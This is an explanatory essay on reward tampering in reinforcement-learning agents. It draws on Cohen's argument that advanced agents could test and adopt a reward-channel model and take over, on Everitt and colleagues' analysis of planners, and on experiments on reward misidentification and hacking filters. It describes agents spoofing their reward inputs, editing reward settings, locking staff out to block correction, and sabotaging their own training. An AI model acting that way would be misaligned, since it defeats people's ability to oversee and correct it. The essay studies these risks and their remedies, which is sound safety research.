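Cohen explains the thought experiment behind the paper in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, compared with how good it could be. The number is always correct, which rules out errors from a badly written reward rule or a careless evaluator. To get the number to the agent, the designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits in the image and gives the agent the result as its reward.

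Two models fit everything the agent has experienced. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. Their predictions differ only if something comes between the box and the camera. If someone holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1, which is the reward the agent receives.

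There are many proximal models, because the number passes through several stages and reward could equal the number at any of them. In the warehouse, a normal delivery puts a parcel on the shelf, a brown patch in the camera's picture, a message on the network and a +1 in the log. Interference can separate these events:

| What happens | Parcel on shelf | Patch in picture | Message on network | +1 in log |
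|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers a brown parcel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone holds a photograph of a parcel in front of the camera | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone sends a forged message | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone edits the log | No | No | No | Yes |

Each kind of interference rules out one more model, but none rules out the model in the last column, because the training software reads its rewards from the log. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that an agent may conclude that its designers were pleased by the reward being sent, and that no observation can prove it wrong.

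A better reward rule would not help, because the number on the magic box is already right. Cohen dislikes the phrase "specification gaming", a common name for cases like the boat that circled the lagoon, because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by thinking harder about the rule.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay about the paper, Cohen argues that other kinds of feedback leave the same ambiguity. For example, designers could tell the agent which of two actions is better, but this information also has to reach the agent through something physical. Removing the signal and letting reward depend directly on hidden facts about the world does not help either. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that problems of this kind are in general unlearnable, even when no action has irreversible effects.

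### Six assumptions

The argument of Cohen and colleagues depends on six assumptions:

| Assumption | Step it supports |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does. | The agent considers both models. |
| 2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them. | It runs a test if the test is worth its cost. |
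| 3. An advanced agent probably has no large inductive bias against the proximal model in favour of the distal one. | It does not dismiss the proximal model in advance. |
| 4. Experiments that separate the two models are possible, and cost little according to both. | The test is worth running, and its result refutes the distal model. |
| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it. | Some course of action gives the agent lasting control of its reward. |
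| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in any game that it is possible to win. | People who try to stop the agent fail. |

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that has tested and adopted the proximal model. The last two concern what happens next. Cohen expects such an agent to take over the world so that nobody can interfere with its reward.

His essay estimates how likely each assumption is to fail for very advanced agents whose builders are not trying to avoid the problem. He deliberately biased these estimates towards safety. They include a 40% chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40% of such agents, and a 25% chance that the third fails for at least 35% of them.

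### Prior odds and a single test

Bayes' rule shows what the agent's past rewards, $D$, can contribute:

$$\frac{P(\text{distal} \mid D)}{P(\text{proximal} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{distal})}{P(D \mid \text{proximal})} \times \frac{P(\text{distal})}{P(\text{proximal})}$$

If both models predict every past reward equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, and the odds do not change. More ordinary deliveries would not change them either, as with the two warehouses that had equal losses. The agent's preference then depends entirely on its prior, the probabilities it gave the models before it saw any data.

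A common prior assigns a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ to a hypothesis that takes $\ell$ bits to describe, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. If the distal model is 10 bits shorter than the proximal one, the odds in its favour are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose the robot leaves the shelf empty and holds a photograph of a parcel in front of the camera, and the log shows +1. If the distal model gave this result a probability of 0.0001 and the proximal model gave it 0.9999, the first factor is 1/9,999. This one observation outweighs the prior preference for the distal model, and the odds become 1,024 to 9,999, or nearly 10 to 1 in favour of the proximal model.

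The number of tests the agent needs depends on how much unexplained error the models allow. If each model allows a 1% chance of error, the odds still favor the distal model by about 10 to 1 after one test that supports the proximal model. A second test with the same result shifts the odds to about 10 to 1 in favor of the proximal model.

### When a test is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the agent's probability for the proximal model, $c$ the reward it gives up by testing, and $G$ the extra reward it could collect later if the proximal model turned out to be true. If the test is conclusive and has no other consequences, it is worth running when

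$$p\,G > c$$

Suppose the robot normally earns +1 every ten steps, and a photograph in front of the camera would earn +1 on every step. The gain is 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of $G = 0.9\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If the test makes the robot miss one delivery, $c = 1$. With odds of 1,024 to 1 against the proximal model, $p$ is about 0.00098.

With γ = 0.9, $G$ is 8.1 and the expected benefit of the test is only 0.008, so the robot should keep delivering parcels. With γ = 0.9999, $G$ is about 9,000 and the expected benefit is 8.8, far more than the robot loses by testing. The robot breaks even at a γ of roughly 0.999. As an extreme case, Cohen says in the Hear This Idea interview that an agent should not bother to test if it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

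The result also depends on what people do when they see the photograph. With γ = 0.9999, the robot's future deliveries are worth about 1,000. If the staff would switch it off for good, a 0.8% chance of detection is enough to make the test not worth running. The fourth assumption therefore requires a test that people do not notice or do not mind. Cohen thinks a very capable agent can usually find one, and that anyone who disagrees has to show that none of the agent's possible actions would work as a test with a small expected loss of reward.

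In some settings, it is easy to show that the data cannot separate the task from the reward channel. A program that plays Go can only place stones, and no legal move changes how the code scores the board. MuZero also cannot plan a test in order to gain information, because its deterministic model predicts only one result for the test.

### Which model is simpler

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for chess programs. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer that simulates the game, and a memory cell that records the winner. A rational agent would then take the distal model for granted.

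He expects the difference to be small for an agent that works in the real world. Such an agent has to model cameras and computers anyway, so it needs only a few more bits to describe reward as what a particular camera sees. He also expects developers to build many advanced agents on pretrained models of the world, so the relevant length is what a hypothesis adds to the model the agent already has. By this measure, MuZero in an Atari game would need a very long addition to describe a reward channel, while a robot built on a vision-language model might need a short one.

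The intended outcome can also be more complicated to describe than the camera's picture. The brown-patch test takes a few lines of code, but "a parcel is on the shelf" has to cover white parcels, crushed parcels and sheets of cardboard. A preference for simplicity might then favour the proximal model, in which reward depends on the picture. Cohen's argument does not depend on that preference, because his third assumption is only that there is no large bias against the proximal model.

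He supports it by comparing such a bias to dogmatism. An agent that dismissed a hypothesis that people find reasonable would probably dismiss many others too, and would perform worse as a result. The comparison is suggestive at best, because an agent could be strongly biased on this question and open-minded on others. The bias needed to stop an agent from testing also depends on the agent's horizon. A preference of 10 bits doesn't stop the far-sighted robot from testing, but one of 30 bits, about a billion to one, does.

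An interviewer asked whether designers could create a bias by putting paper in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen answered that a modified proximal model could still fit the data. If the designers press a button to mark a false reward, the modified model is "reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button". This model is a little longer, and if the exception takes 5 bits, the odds shift by a factor of 32 towards the distal model. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether many such exceptions could add up to a large enough bias.

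### Whether a trained network holds both models

The paper analyses an idealised agent. AIXI, a well-known agent of this kind, has a probability distribution over all computable environments and, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, may explore because the information will be valuable later. MuZero, by contrast, has one set of weights and outputs one expected reward per step. After training on ordinary deliveries, it might predict a reward of 0, 1 or something in between for a photograph in front of the camera, depending on how the network extrapolates. It need not contain two models with a probability assigned to each.

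Cohen replies that training can produce hypothesis testing without anyone designing it. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games and gets 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use the first few attempts to find out what earns points. If training keeps selecting for success, it should eventually produce networks whose computations amount to forming and testing hypotheses.

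VariBAD's systematic search for a hidden goal supports part of this, but its training tasks differed in where the goal was. For a network to learn to keep considering both the distal and proximal models in the same way, some of its training tasks would have to reward the outcome and others the signal, or it would have to generalise from other kinds of uncertainty. No experiment described so far tests such generalisation.

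Agents can also commit to one explanation. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites it as a case where agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. CoinRun shows that a network can fit data that support two goals without treating both as possible. Cohen says of a similar example that a capable agent would try the more plausible goal, observe the reward and correct itself, and he expects agents that cannot do this to be of limited use. CoinRun doesn't refute him, because his argument concerns far more advanced agents, and an agent in such a test may receive no reward to learn from.

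The interviewers put another objection to Cohen, from Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target". It holds that reward is a tool for selecting or adjusting policies, and that the agent never has to represent it. Similarly, a breeder can keep choosing the dog that does a trick best without any of the dogs learning why the breeder chose them.

Cohen suggests dropping the word "reward" and considering any observation that the agent treats as evidence about its goal, such as the score on the screen. An agent that faces new games needs such observations, and it can interfere with their physical source. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at collecting reward in general without trying to. He responds to the claim that a chess program "just wants to win at chess" by saying that this restates his distal model, and that an agent would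 need an enormous bias to keep that model in the open world.

Critics have replied that knowing about a source of reward does not make anyone pursue it. A monk may predict that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them, because taking them would change what he values. Cohen answers that the deeper reason for an agent's behaviour is irrelevant if it does in fact pursue reward. But the reason can matter, because a player who wants a high score without cheating, as in the critics' example, would leave the scoreboard alone. The comparison with the monk fits a learned policy better than MuZero's search, which ranks plans by predicted reward and value and has no separate values that could overrule that ranking.

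Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people aim at that, so they might also seem to be a counterexample. Cohen says evolution is slow and selection acts only on what really happens. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. A reinforcement learning system with a model of the world can also train its policy on imagined situations. Planners such as Dreamer do this, but their imagined rewards come from the reward predictor. If that predictor has no data on a covered camera, a policy trained on an imagined one is trained on the predictor's guess.

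### Interference that happens by accident

The odds stay fixed only while nothing separates the task from the channel, and ordinary faults can separate them without any action by the agent. In the earlier example, a box blocked the camera's view in 10% of deliveries. A distal model that treats these failures as random noise loses 0.47 bits per delivery compared with a model that includes the camera's view, so a 10-bit preference for the distal model lasts about 21 deliveries. In his essay, Cohen makes a similar point about training an AI system on statements that people have labelled true or false. A single mistaken label refutes the hypothesis that the labels track truth, if that hypothesis allows no errors.

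Blocked deliveries are not enough to give the agent the proximal model, though. They refute "a parcel on the shelf always earns +1", but they fit both "a parcel in clear view earns +1" and "a brown patch in the picture earns +1". Only an unearned reward, such as +1 for a sheet of cardboard, can separate these two. A model could therefore learn a good deal about the camera from data full of missed parcels without learning whether a photograph would earn the reward.

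### Learned reward functions that pick the wrong feature

Experiments on learned reward functions show what networks do when several explanations fit their data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward. The researchers took a well-trained policy, added varying amounts of random behaviour, and used the true reward to label which of two runs was better. A network then learned a reward function $r$ from 52,326 of these pairs by maximising the probability of the labels:

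$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total learned rewards of the two runs. Finally, the researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Learned reward of the policy trained on it | Learned reward of the policy trained on true reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
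|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave more reward to the policy that performed worse, so the fault was in the function, not in the policy's training. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast because high speed was associated with slightly higher reward in the data. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the network learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

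Removing features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, does affect the true reward. Larger networks did not reliably help either. When the simulated labels contained errors, accuracy remained high while the policies got much worse, and some reward functions with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. The functions learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training data than those learned from clean labels, but further from it in the situations that the new policies reached.

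Hiding a cause of reward was especially harmful. When the reward network could not observe the food on the spoon, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited observations had a 99% success rate when trained on the true reward, so the hidden information was needed to learn what earns reward but not to do the task.

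*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* calls this kind of failure "reward confusion." The wrong-object failures in *CriticHack* were a related problem with a learned evaluator.

Tien and colleagues' results support one part of the argument about reward channels. A network's predictions can be almost perfect on familiar data even when it relies on something other than the intended cause. An agent can expose this difference without planning a test. The robots did so by maximising the learned reward, which led them straight to situations where it disagreed with the true reward.

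But a program produced the labels in these experiments, so there was no reward channel that the robot could affect. The scratching task also gives some reason to doubt that networks readily learn complicated causes, such as a reward channel made up of a camera, a program and a network. The true reward in that task depended on the combination of contact, force and the previous point of contact, and the network failed to learn this combination even though it received all the necessary information. Performance rose sharply once the researchers supplied a single ready-made feature that indicated a successful scratch.

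Spurious features and reward channels also differ in how new data affect a model that relies on them. The robot's learned reward function stayed fixed while the policy trained, so spinning kept earning reward. If the robot had received the true reward, the first few spins would have earned little and the error would have started to shrink. But an agent that puts a photograph in front of the camera receives exactly the reward that the proximal model predicts, so more data further support that model.

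A participant in an online discussion proposed an experiment that includes a reward channel. The agent has a task, and a pattern of buttons at the end of each episode determines its reward. In 99% of episodes the reward depends on whether the agent completed the task, and in the other 1% it is random. If the random reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance, task and reward disagree in 0.5% of episodes. A predictor that can see the buttons and learns what they mean gains about 0.045 bits per episode, which would offset a 10-bit preference for the task in about 220 episodes.

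The proposer nevertheless expected agents trained by gradient descent to learn the task and almost never touch the buttons, as long as pressing them at random usually gave a very bad reward. If random presses did little harm, the proposer expected a sizeable fraction of agents to learn to use them.

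## How planners use a model of the reward mechanism

A model of the camera, the network and the reward rule affects a planner's behaviour only through the scores the planner gives to predicted futures. Two planners with the same model can predict the same future and score it very differently.

### Two planners with one world model

Suppose the server keeps the reward for a delivery in a settings file that the robot can change from a terminal in the warehouse. A delivery takes five steps and earns +1. Driving to the terminal and raising the reward per delivery to 10 also takes five steps. Two planners have the same accurate model of this setup, and both look 20 steps ahead without discounting.

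The record-based planner adds up the rewards that it expects the server to record. The present-rule planner predicts the same events but scores them by the rule in force when it makes the plan:

$$V_{\text{record}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{20} r_{t+i}\right] \qquad V_{\text{present}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{20} R_t(s_{t+i})\right]$$

Here $r_{t+i}$ is the reward in the log, and $R_t$ is today's rule applied to a future state.

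| Plan | Deliveries | Record-based score | Present-rule score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver for all 20 steps | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Change the file, then deliver | 3 | 30 | 3 |

The record-based planner changes the file, while the present-rule planner delivers parcels. Both predict that the log would show 30 after the change, so their prediction losses are equal and a more accurate model would not make them behave more alike. The record-based planner would leave the file unchanged, despite knowing about it, if the terminal allowed a reward of at most 1.3 per delivery. Three deliveries would then earn at most 3.9, less than the planner would earn by skipping the trip and delivering one more parcel.

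Everitt and colleagues give pseudocode for both designs. They call the present-rule design current-RF (reward function) optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. A program that can rewrite its own reward function needs a fixed standard for judging the rewrite, and Schmidhuber proposed using its current reward function.

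### Where an incentive to tamper comes from

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out when a design gives an agent a reason to tamper. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward the agent tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else, such as the contents of the settings file. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

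The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. For the record-based planner, one path runs from the action through the parcels on the shelf to the reward, and another runs through the settings file. For the present-rule planner, later rewards depend on the file as it is now. No action can change what the file contains now, so only the path through the parcels remains.

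A path is necessary for an incentive but not sufficient. For example, if every state already earned the maximum reward, the record-based planner would gain nothing by changing the file. The method analyzes only incentives, not whether an agent is capable enough to find a way to tamper, and the paper reports no experiments.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes reward, the program's output, or the feedback that people use to update it. In some versions of *Super Mario*, for example, a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code, and a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. In input tampering, the program stays intact but receives false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver, use it to appear to have reached its destination,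 and stop driving.

Changing the settings file is tampering of the first kind, and holding a photograph in front of the shelf camera is the second. The boat that circled the lagoon did neither, because it exploited a bad rule without changing the program or its inputs. Whether a change counts as tampering also depends on what the designers assumed. Staff who update the file as planned are not tampering, but a robot that keeps them away from the terminal is tampering.

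### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a small gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal})$$

The designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If the agent passes a tile that represents the user, the user corrects the two reward parameters, called θ, to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two other tiles hold the θ values, and stepping on one switches its value between −1 and +1.

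An optimal record-based planner sets both values to +1 and collects everything. The present-rule planner has no incentive to do this, but its behaviour depends on how it treats its own future choices. After a correction, it will choose by the corrected function and may undo its earlier actions. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and later clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI).

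A TI-considering planner takes these later choices into account. In the gridworld, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because a corrected agent would stop collecting them. A TI-ignoring planner plans as if it would follow its current reward function forever. Its plans assign no value to avoiding the user or stepping on the tiles, so it accepts the correction on its way and then gathers diamonds.

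The same difference appears in the warehouse. Suppose the rule rewards brown parcels, and in five steps the staff will change it to reward only white ones. The robot could use those five steps to lock the terminal. These are the scores that each planner would give under the present rule:

| Plan | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver and let the staff make the change | 1 | 4 |
| Lock the terminal, then deliver | 3 | 3 |

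The TI-considering planner locks the terminal because it correctly predicts that it would otherwise deliver one brown parcel and then three white ones, which are worth nothing by the present rule. The TI-ignoring planner wrongly assumes it will deliver four brown parcels whatever the staff do. This mistake is useful because it leaves the staff in control.

Because of this mistake, a TI-ignoring planner has no reason to protect the file from an accident or an intruder. The better choice of planner therefore depends on whether the designers worry more about unwanted changes or about an agent that resists wanted ones. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values each action as if the best known actions will follow, tends to be TI-ignoring. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering.

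Present-rule planning removes the incentive only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can read the settings file, the robot might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For a TI-considering planner, the file's contents must also provide no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the planner could edit the file to learn from the user's reaction.

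Even when the assumptions hold, the planner maximises whatever reward rule it has. Its score does not reward the agent in the gridworld for seeking a correction from the user, and the agent would have kept collecting rocks if its route had not led past the user's tile.

### Planning for what the user intended

Another remedy is to have the agent try to maximise the intended reward function and treat the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the gridworld, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It cannot raise its score by changing the evidence, because its score depends on what the user wants, not on the state of the tiles.

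Once a model includes the whole reward process, representing the designer's purpose usually does not improve reward prediction. The designer's purpose matters in this design because people have written it into the planner's score.

The designers also have to specify a formula for how evidence such as corrections relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relationship from experience. If the formula is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent also has an incentive to learn more about what the user wants, which is often welcome but could extend to interrogating the user by force.

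In a variant that doesn't require specifying that formula, the agent predicts how the user would have updated the reward function if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, then maximises the reward function that would have resulted. This works only if the agent can learn what causes updates and the same causes would operate under that policy. Like the first version, this agent can ignore a real correction, here one that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

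### Applying the present rule to false inputs

Suppose the robot needs five steps to put the photograph in front of the camera, and the log then shows +1 on each of the remaining 15 steps. The record-based planner prefers this to delivering because the predicted total in the log is 15 rather than 4.

The present-rule planner's choice depends on what its rule takes as input. If it predicts the camera's future pictures and applies the brown-patch program to them, it also gets 15, because the program hasn't changed and the patch will appear in the pictures. If it applies a rule about parcels to its own estimate of where the parcels are, it gets 0.

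Bill Hibbard proposed the second arrangement in 2012, and Everitt and colleagues call it belief-based reward. The agent forms beliefs from its observations, and the reward function takes those beliefs as input. In a second version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can cover its view with pictures of diamonds, which then move with it. Because the agent sees correctly at first and can remove the pictures later, tracking where the real diamonds are helps its model predict future observations.

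A belief-based reward function needs beliefs that include the relevant facts, and it has to read them correctly. Retraining the model can change how it encodes those beliefs. The pair (0.9, 0.1) might mean "probably on the shelf" before retraining and "probably on the floor" afterwards, and an unchanged reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering planner has a reason to prevent such changes to its model.

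In principle, a reward function could also use the complete history of actions and observations, and give reward only to an agent that has followed a policy known to do the task. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers could write down that policy, it would be easier to program it directly.

An agent has less incentive to falsify the evaluator's inputs when it relies on the same observations, because it would also be corrupting its own information. The warehouse robot doesn't use the shelf camera to navigate, so covering the lens doesn't impair its navigation. Changing the inputs can't solve the problem of crushed parcels, because even a planner that tracks parcels perfectly will deliver crushed ones if its reward rule counts them.

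### Which kind of planner MuZero is

MuZero's search adds up predicted rewards and a predicted value, and training fits both to recorded rewards. That makes MuZero a record-based planner, with no separate reward rule that it could apply to imagined states. This classification comes from analysis, not experiment, and Everitt and colleagues do not classify MuZero.

It may still behave like a present-rule planner for a long time. If the settings file never changed during training, every brown parcel in the training data earned +1, and the reward predictor will probably keep predicting +1 after an imagined change to the file. The search then scores the two plans in the first table at 4 and 3, so the robot delivers. This behavior can change if the predictor is trained on new data that shows how changing the file affects reward.

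Suppose that 1% of the deliveries in the training data took place while the file was set to 10. A model whose latent state doesn't include the setting does best, under squared error, by predicting 1.09 for every delivery. The search still prefers to deliver, by 4.36 to 3.27. The average squared error, however, is

$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times (10 - 1)^2 \approx 0.80$$

per delivery. That is five times the error from ignoring colour in the earlier mix of brown and white parcels, where a fifth of the parcels were white. A rare change can therefore create strong pressure to represent the setting if it changes the reward a lot. (The pressure would be weaker in MuZero's Atari version, which compresses large rewards.) Once the latent state includes the setting and the model predicts 10 after a change, the scores become 4 and 30.

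The model also has to predict that the robot's own actions can change the setting. It can learn this separately from the setting's effect on rewards. For example, the robot might learn what a setting of 10 does to rewards from days when the staff changed the file, and learn at other times that pressing keys on a terminal changes what the screen shows. A planner that combined the two could estimate the value of a change it had never made. A model-free robot would normally have to make the change by accident before learning its value.

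The evidence on MuZero gives some reason to doubt that it would combine them. He et al. found that its model made larger errors on action sequences the agent was unlikely to take, and that the policy network steered the search away from them. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.01 to turning towards the terminal. After 49 simulations, that untried action has an exploration bonus of only about 0.09, while the values of other actions range from 0 to 1. In a search of 50 simulations, the robot may never consider it.

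Distance is another obstacle, because the first delivery at the higher reward comes on the tenth step. A shallow search therefore depends on the value predictor to assign a high value to the state after the change. The predictor can learn to do this from value targets that start at such a state. With the ten recorded rewards that MuZero used in Atari, each target would include two deliveries with a reward of 10 each.

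*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering by reinforcement-learning agents as a serious concern. The paper compares the agent to a bear whose trainer gives it fish for doing tricks. Standard theory assumes that the bear cannot interfere with the trainer, so it can get more fish only by doing tricks. A real AI system, however, may be able to gain access to the computer that calculates its reward. The paper adds that an AI would need to understand computing and machine learning very well to predict correctly that tampering it had never tried would work. MuZero has no such understanding, but a planner built on a pretrained language model could have some.

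### Whether reward becomes the goal

Calling MuZero record-based describes the number its search maximises. Researchers disagree about whether that makes reward the agent's goal.

Alex Turner argues in "Reward is not the optimization target" that an agent never has to represent reward, but he later added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods. A policy trained with these methods can deliver parcels without comparing expected rewards.

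One argument is that reinforcement learning often trains a value predictor solely to estimate future reward, so an agent would naturally adopt that reward as its goal. This argument is weak for policy-gradient training, where the value predictor is usually used only to calculate updates, not to choose actions. It is much stronger for MuZero, whose search uses predicted rewards and values to choose every move.

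Critics of Turner's argument also expect more capable models to learn a goal very close to reward, since such a goal fits the training data best. But ordinary deliveries fit that goal and the goal of delivering brown parcels equally well, so the critics need either data that distinguish the two goals or some reason why training would favour the log.

Another position is that a model-based agent pursues whatever its learned reward and value predictors rate highly, which is not generally the reward signal. Its supporters agree that an agent that plans ahead is pursuing something, because its developers built planning into it. They see training as a separate process that adjusts the predictors' ratings by simple rules whenever a reward differs from the prediction.

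On this view, what the planner comes to value depends largely on which features get credit for a surprising reward. If an unexpected +1 arrives while the robot's latent state represents a parcel, a shelf and a server, training may raise the ratings of all three. The planner could then place some value on the log itself while still valuing parcels, much as most people like to feel good but also care about other things. If the designers gave rewards with a remote control, the robot might or might not try to take it from them.

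Another danger is that a planner that understood its own training could foresee that training would change its ratings, and could sabotage the training to keep its current ratings. The TI-considering planner avoids the user for a similar reason, but it protects a written rule instead of a learned value predictor. MuZero has no obvious way to form such a plan, because its loss does not train it to model its own training.

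Others reply that an analysis can assume reward maximisation if it is about planners designed to maximise reward. Everitt and colleagues define their standard agent as such a planner, so their conclusions about it hold regardless of what goals other agents acquire.

Much of the disagreement about MuZero comes from using "reward" for both the reward the model predicts and the reward recorded in the log. The search is built to maximise predicted reward, which may differ from logged reward. Suppose the model predicts 0 for putting a photograph in front of the camera, but the log would record +1. The search then doesn't favour that action, so the robot may never collect the record that would correct the prediction. If a visitor happens to hold up a photograph and +1 is logged, training on the reward loss begins to correct it. How closely the planner's objective matches logged reward therefore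 depends partly on chance events during training.

### A 2026 experiment with learned reward models

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which a MuZero-style planner could tamper with its reward. The closest experiment, in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), uses a learned reward model to protect agents that do not plan their actions. It puts a filter around two standard model-free algorithms, DDQN for discrete actions and TD3 for continuous ones.

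When a new experience brings a reward that differs clearly from the reward model's prediction, the program makes two copies of the agent. One trains on the old data, and the other trains for the same time on the old data plus the new experience. The program then runs both policies for a fixed number of steps. For each policy, it adds up the discounted rewards that the agent's current reward model predicts, plus the discounted value that the agent's current value function gives to the final state.

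MuZero's search calculates the same kind of total for a path, but this program uses the total to decide what the agent learns from. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the program discards that experience and restarts the episode.

One of the seven tests is a version of rocks and diamonds in which diamonds earn +1 per step and rocks earn −1. The agent can use a switch that changes the observed reward for rocks to +10. The ordinary algorithm learned to exploit the switch, while the filtered agent did about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the true reward. The pattern was similar in the other tests, with ten runs of each method. The filter made training on the continuous-control tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

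When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single training step, the check did not reliably prevent hacking, so the longer comparison was necessary. The agent's behaviour changed only once its value function favoured the hack, and by then the reward model favoured it too. The check therefore has to use the present standard before the new data alter it.

They also removed the filter and trained an agent with a frozen reward model, which is the closest of their variants to planning with the present reward function. This agent performed as well as the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed where the frozen model contained errors. In a task where the agent should avoid a punishment cell even when no supervisor is present, true performance fell sharply. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything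 achievable while true performance collapsed. Tien and colleagues' robots failed in much the same way when they maximised a fixed learned reward.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if their scores are within ε of the true intended return for both copies, the filter never admits an experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. But their bound on ε uses the reward model's largest error over all states and actions, including states after the switch, which the initial training data do not cover.

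The filter also depends on an early period without hacking. In a box-moving task, 300 training steps in a version without the loophole were enough for every run, but without this training the filtered agent behaved like the unfiltered one. The researchers removed the loophole from all four gridworlds to collect this early data, so they had to know what the loophole was. Random behaviour was enough for the three continuous-control tasks because it rarely triggered the hack.

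Most of the scoring runs used the real environment or its true dynamics instead of a learned model. The researchers report trying a learned model only in the box-moving task, where it worked. In another gridworld, the agent waters tomatoes and can step into a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The filter prevented this hack only when the researchers supplied a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes. As with the photograph, judging the future by the current reward function did not help when the function's inputs were false.
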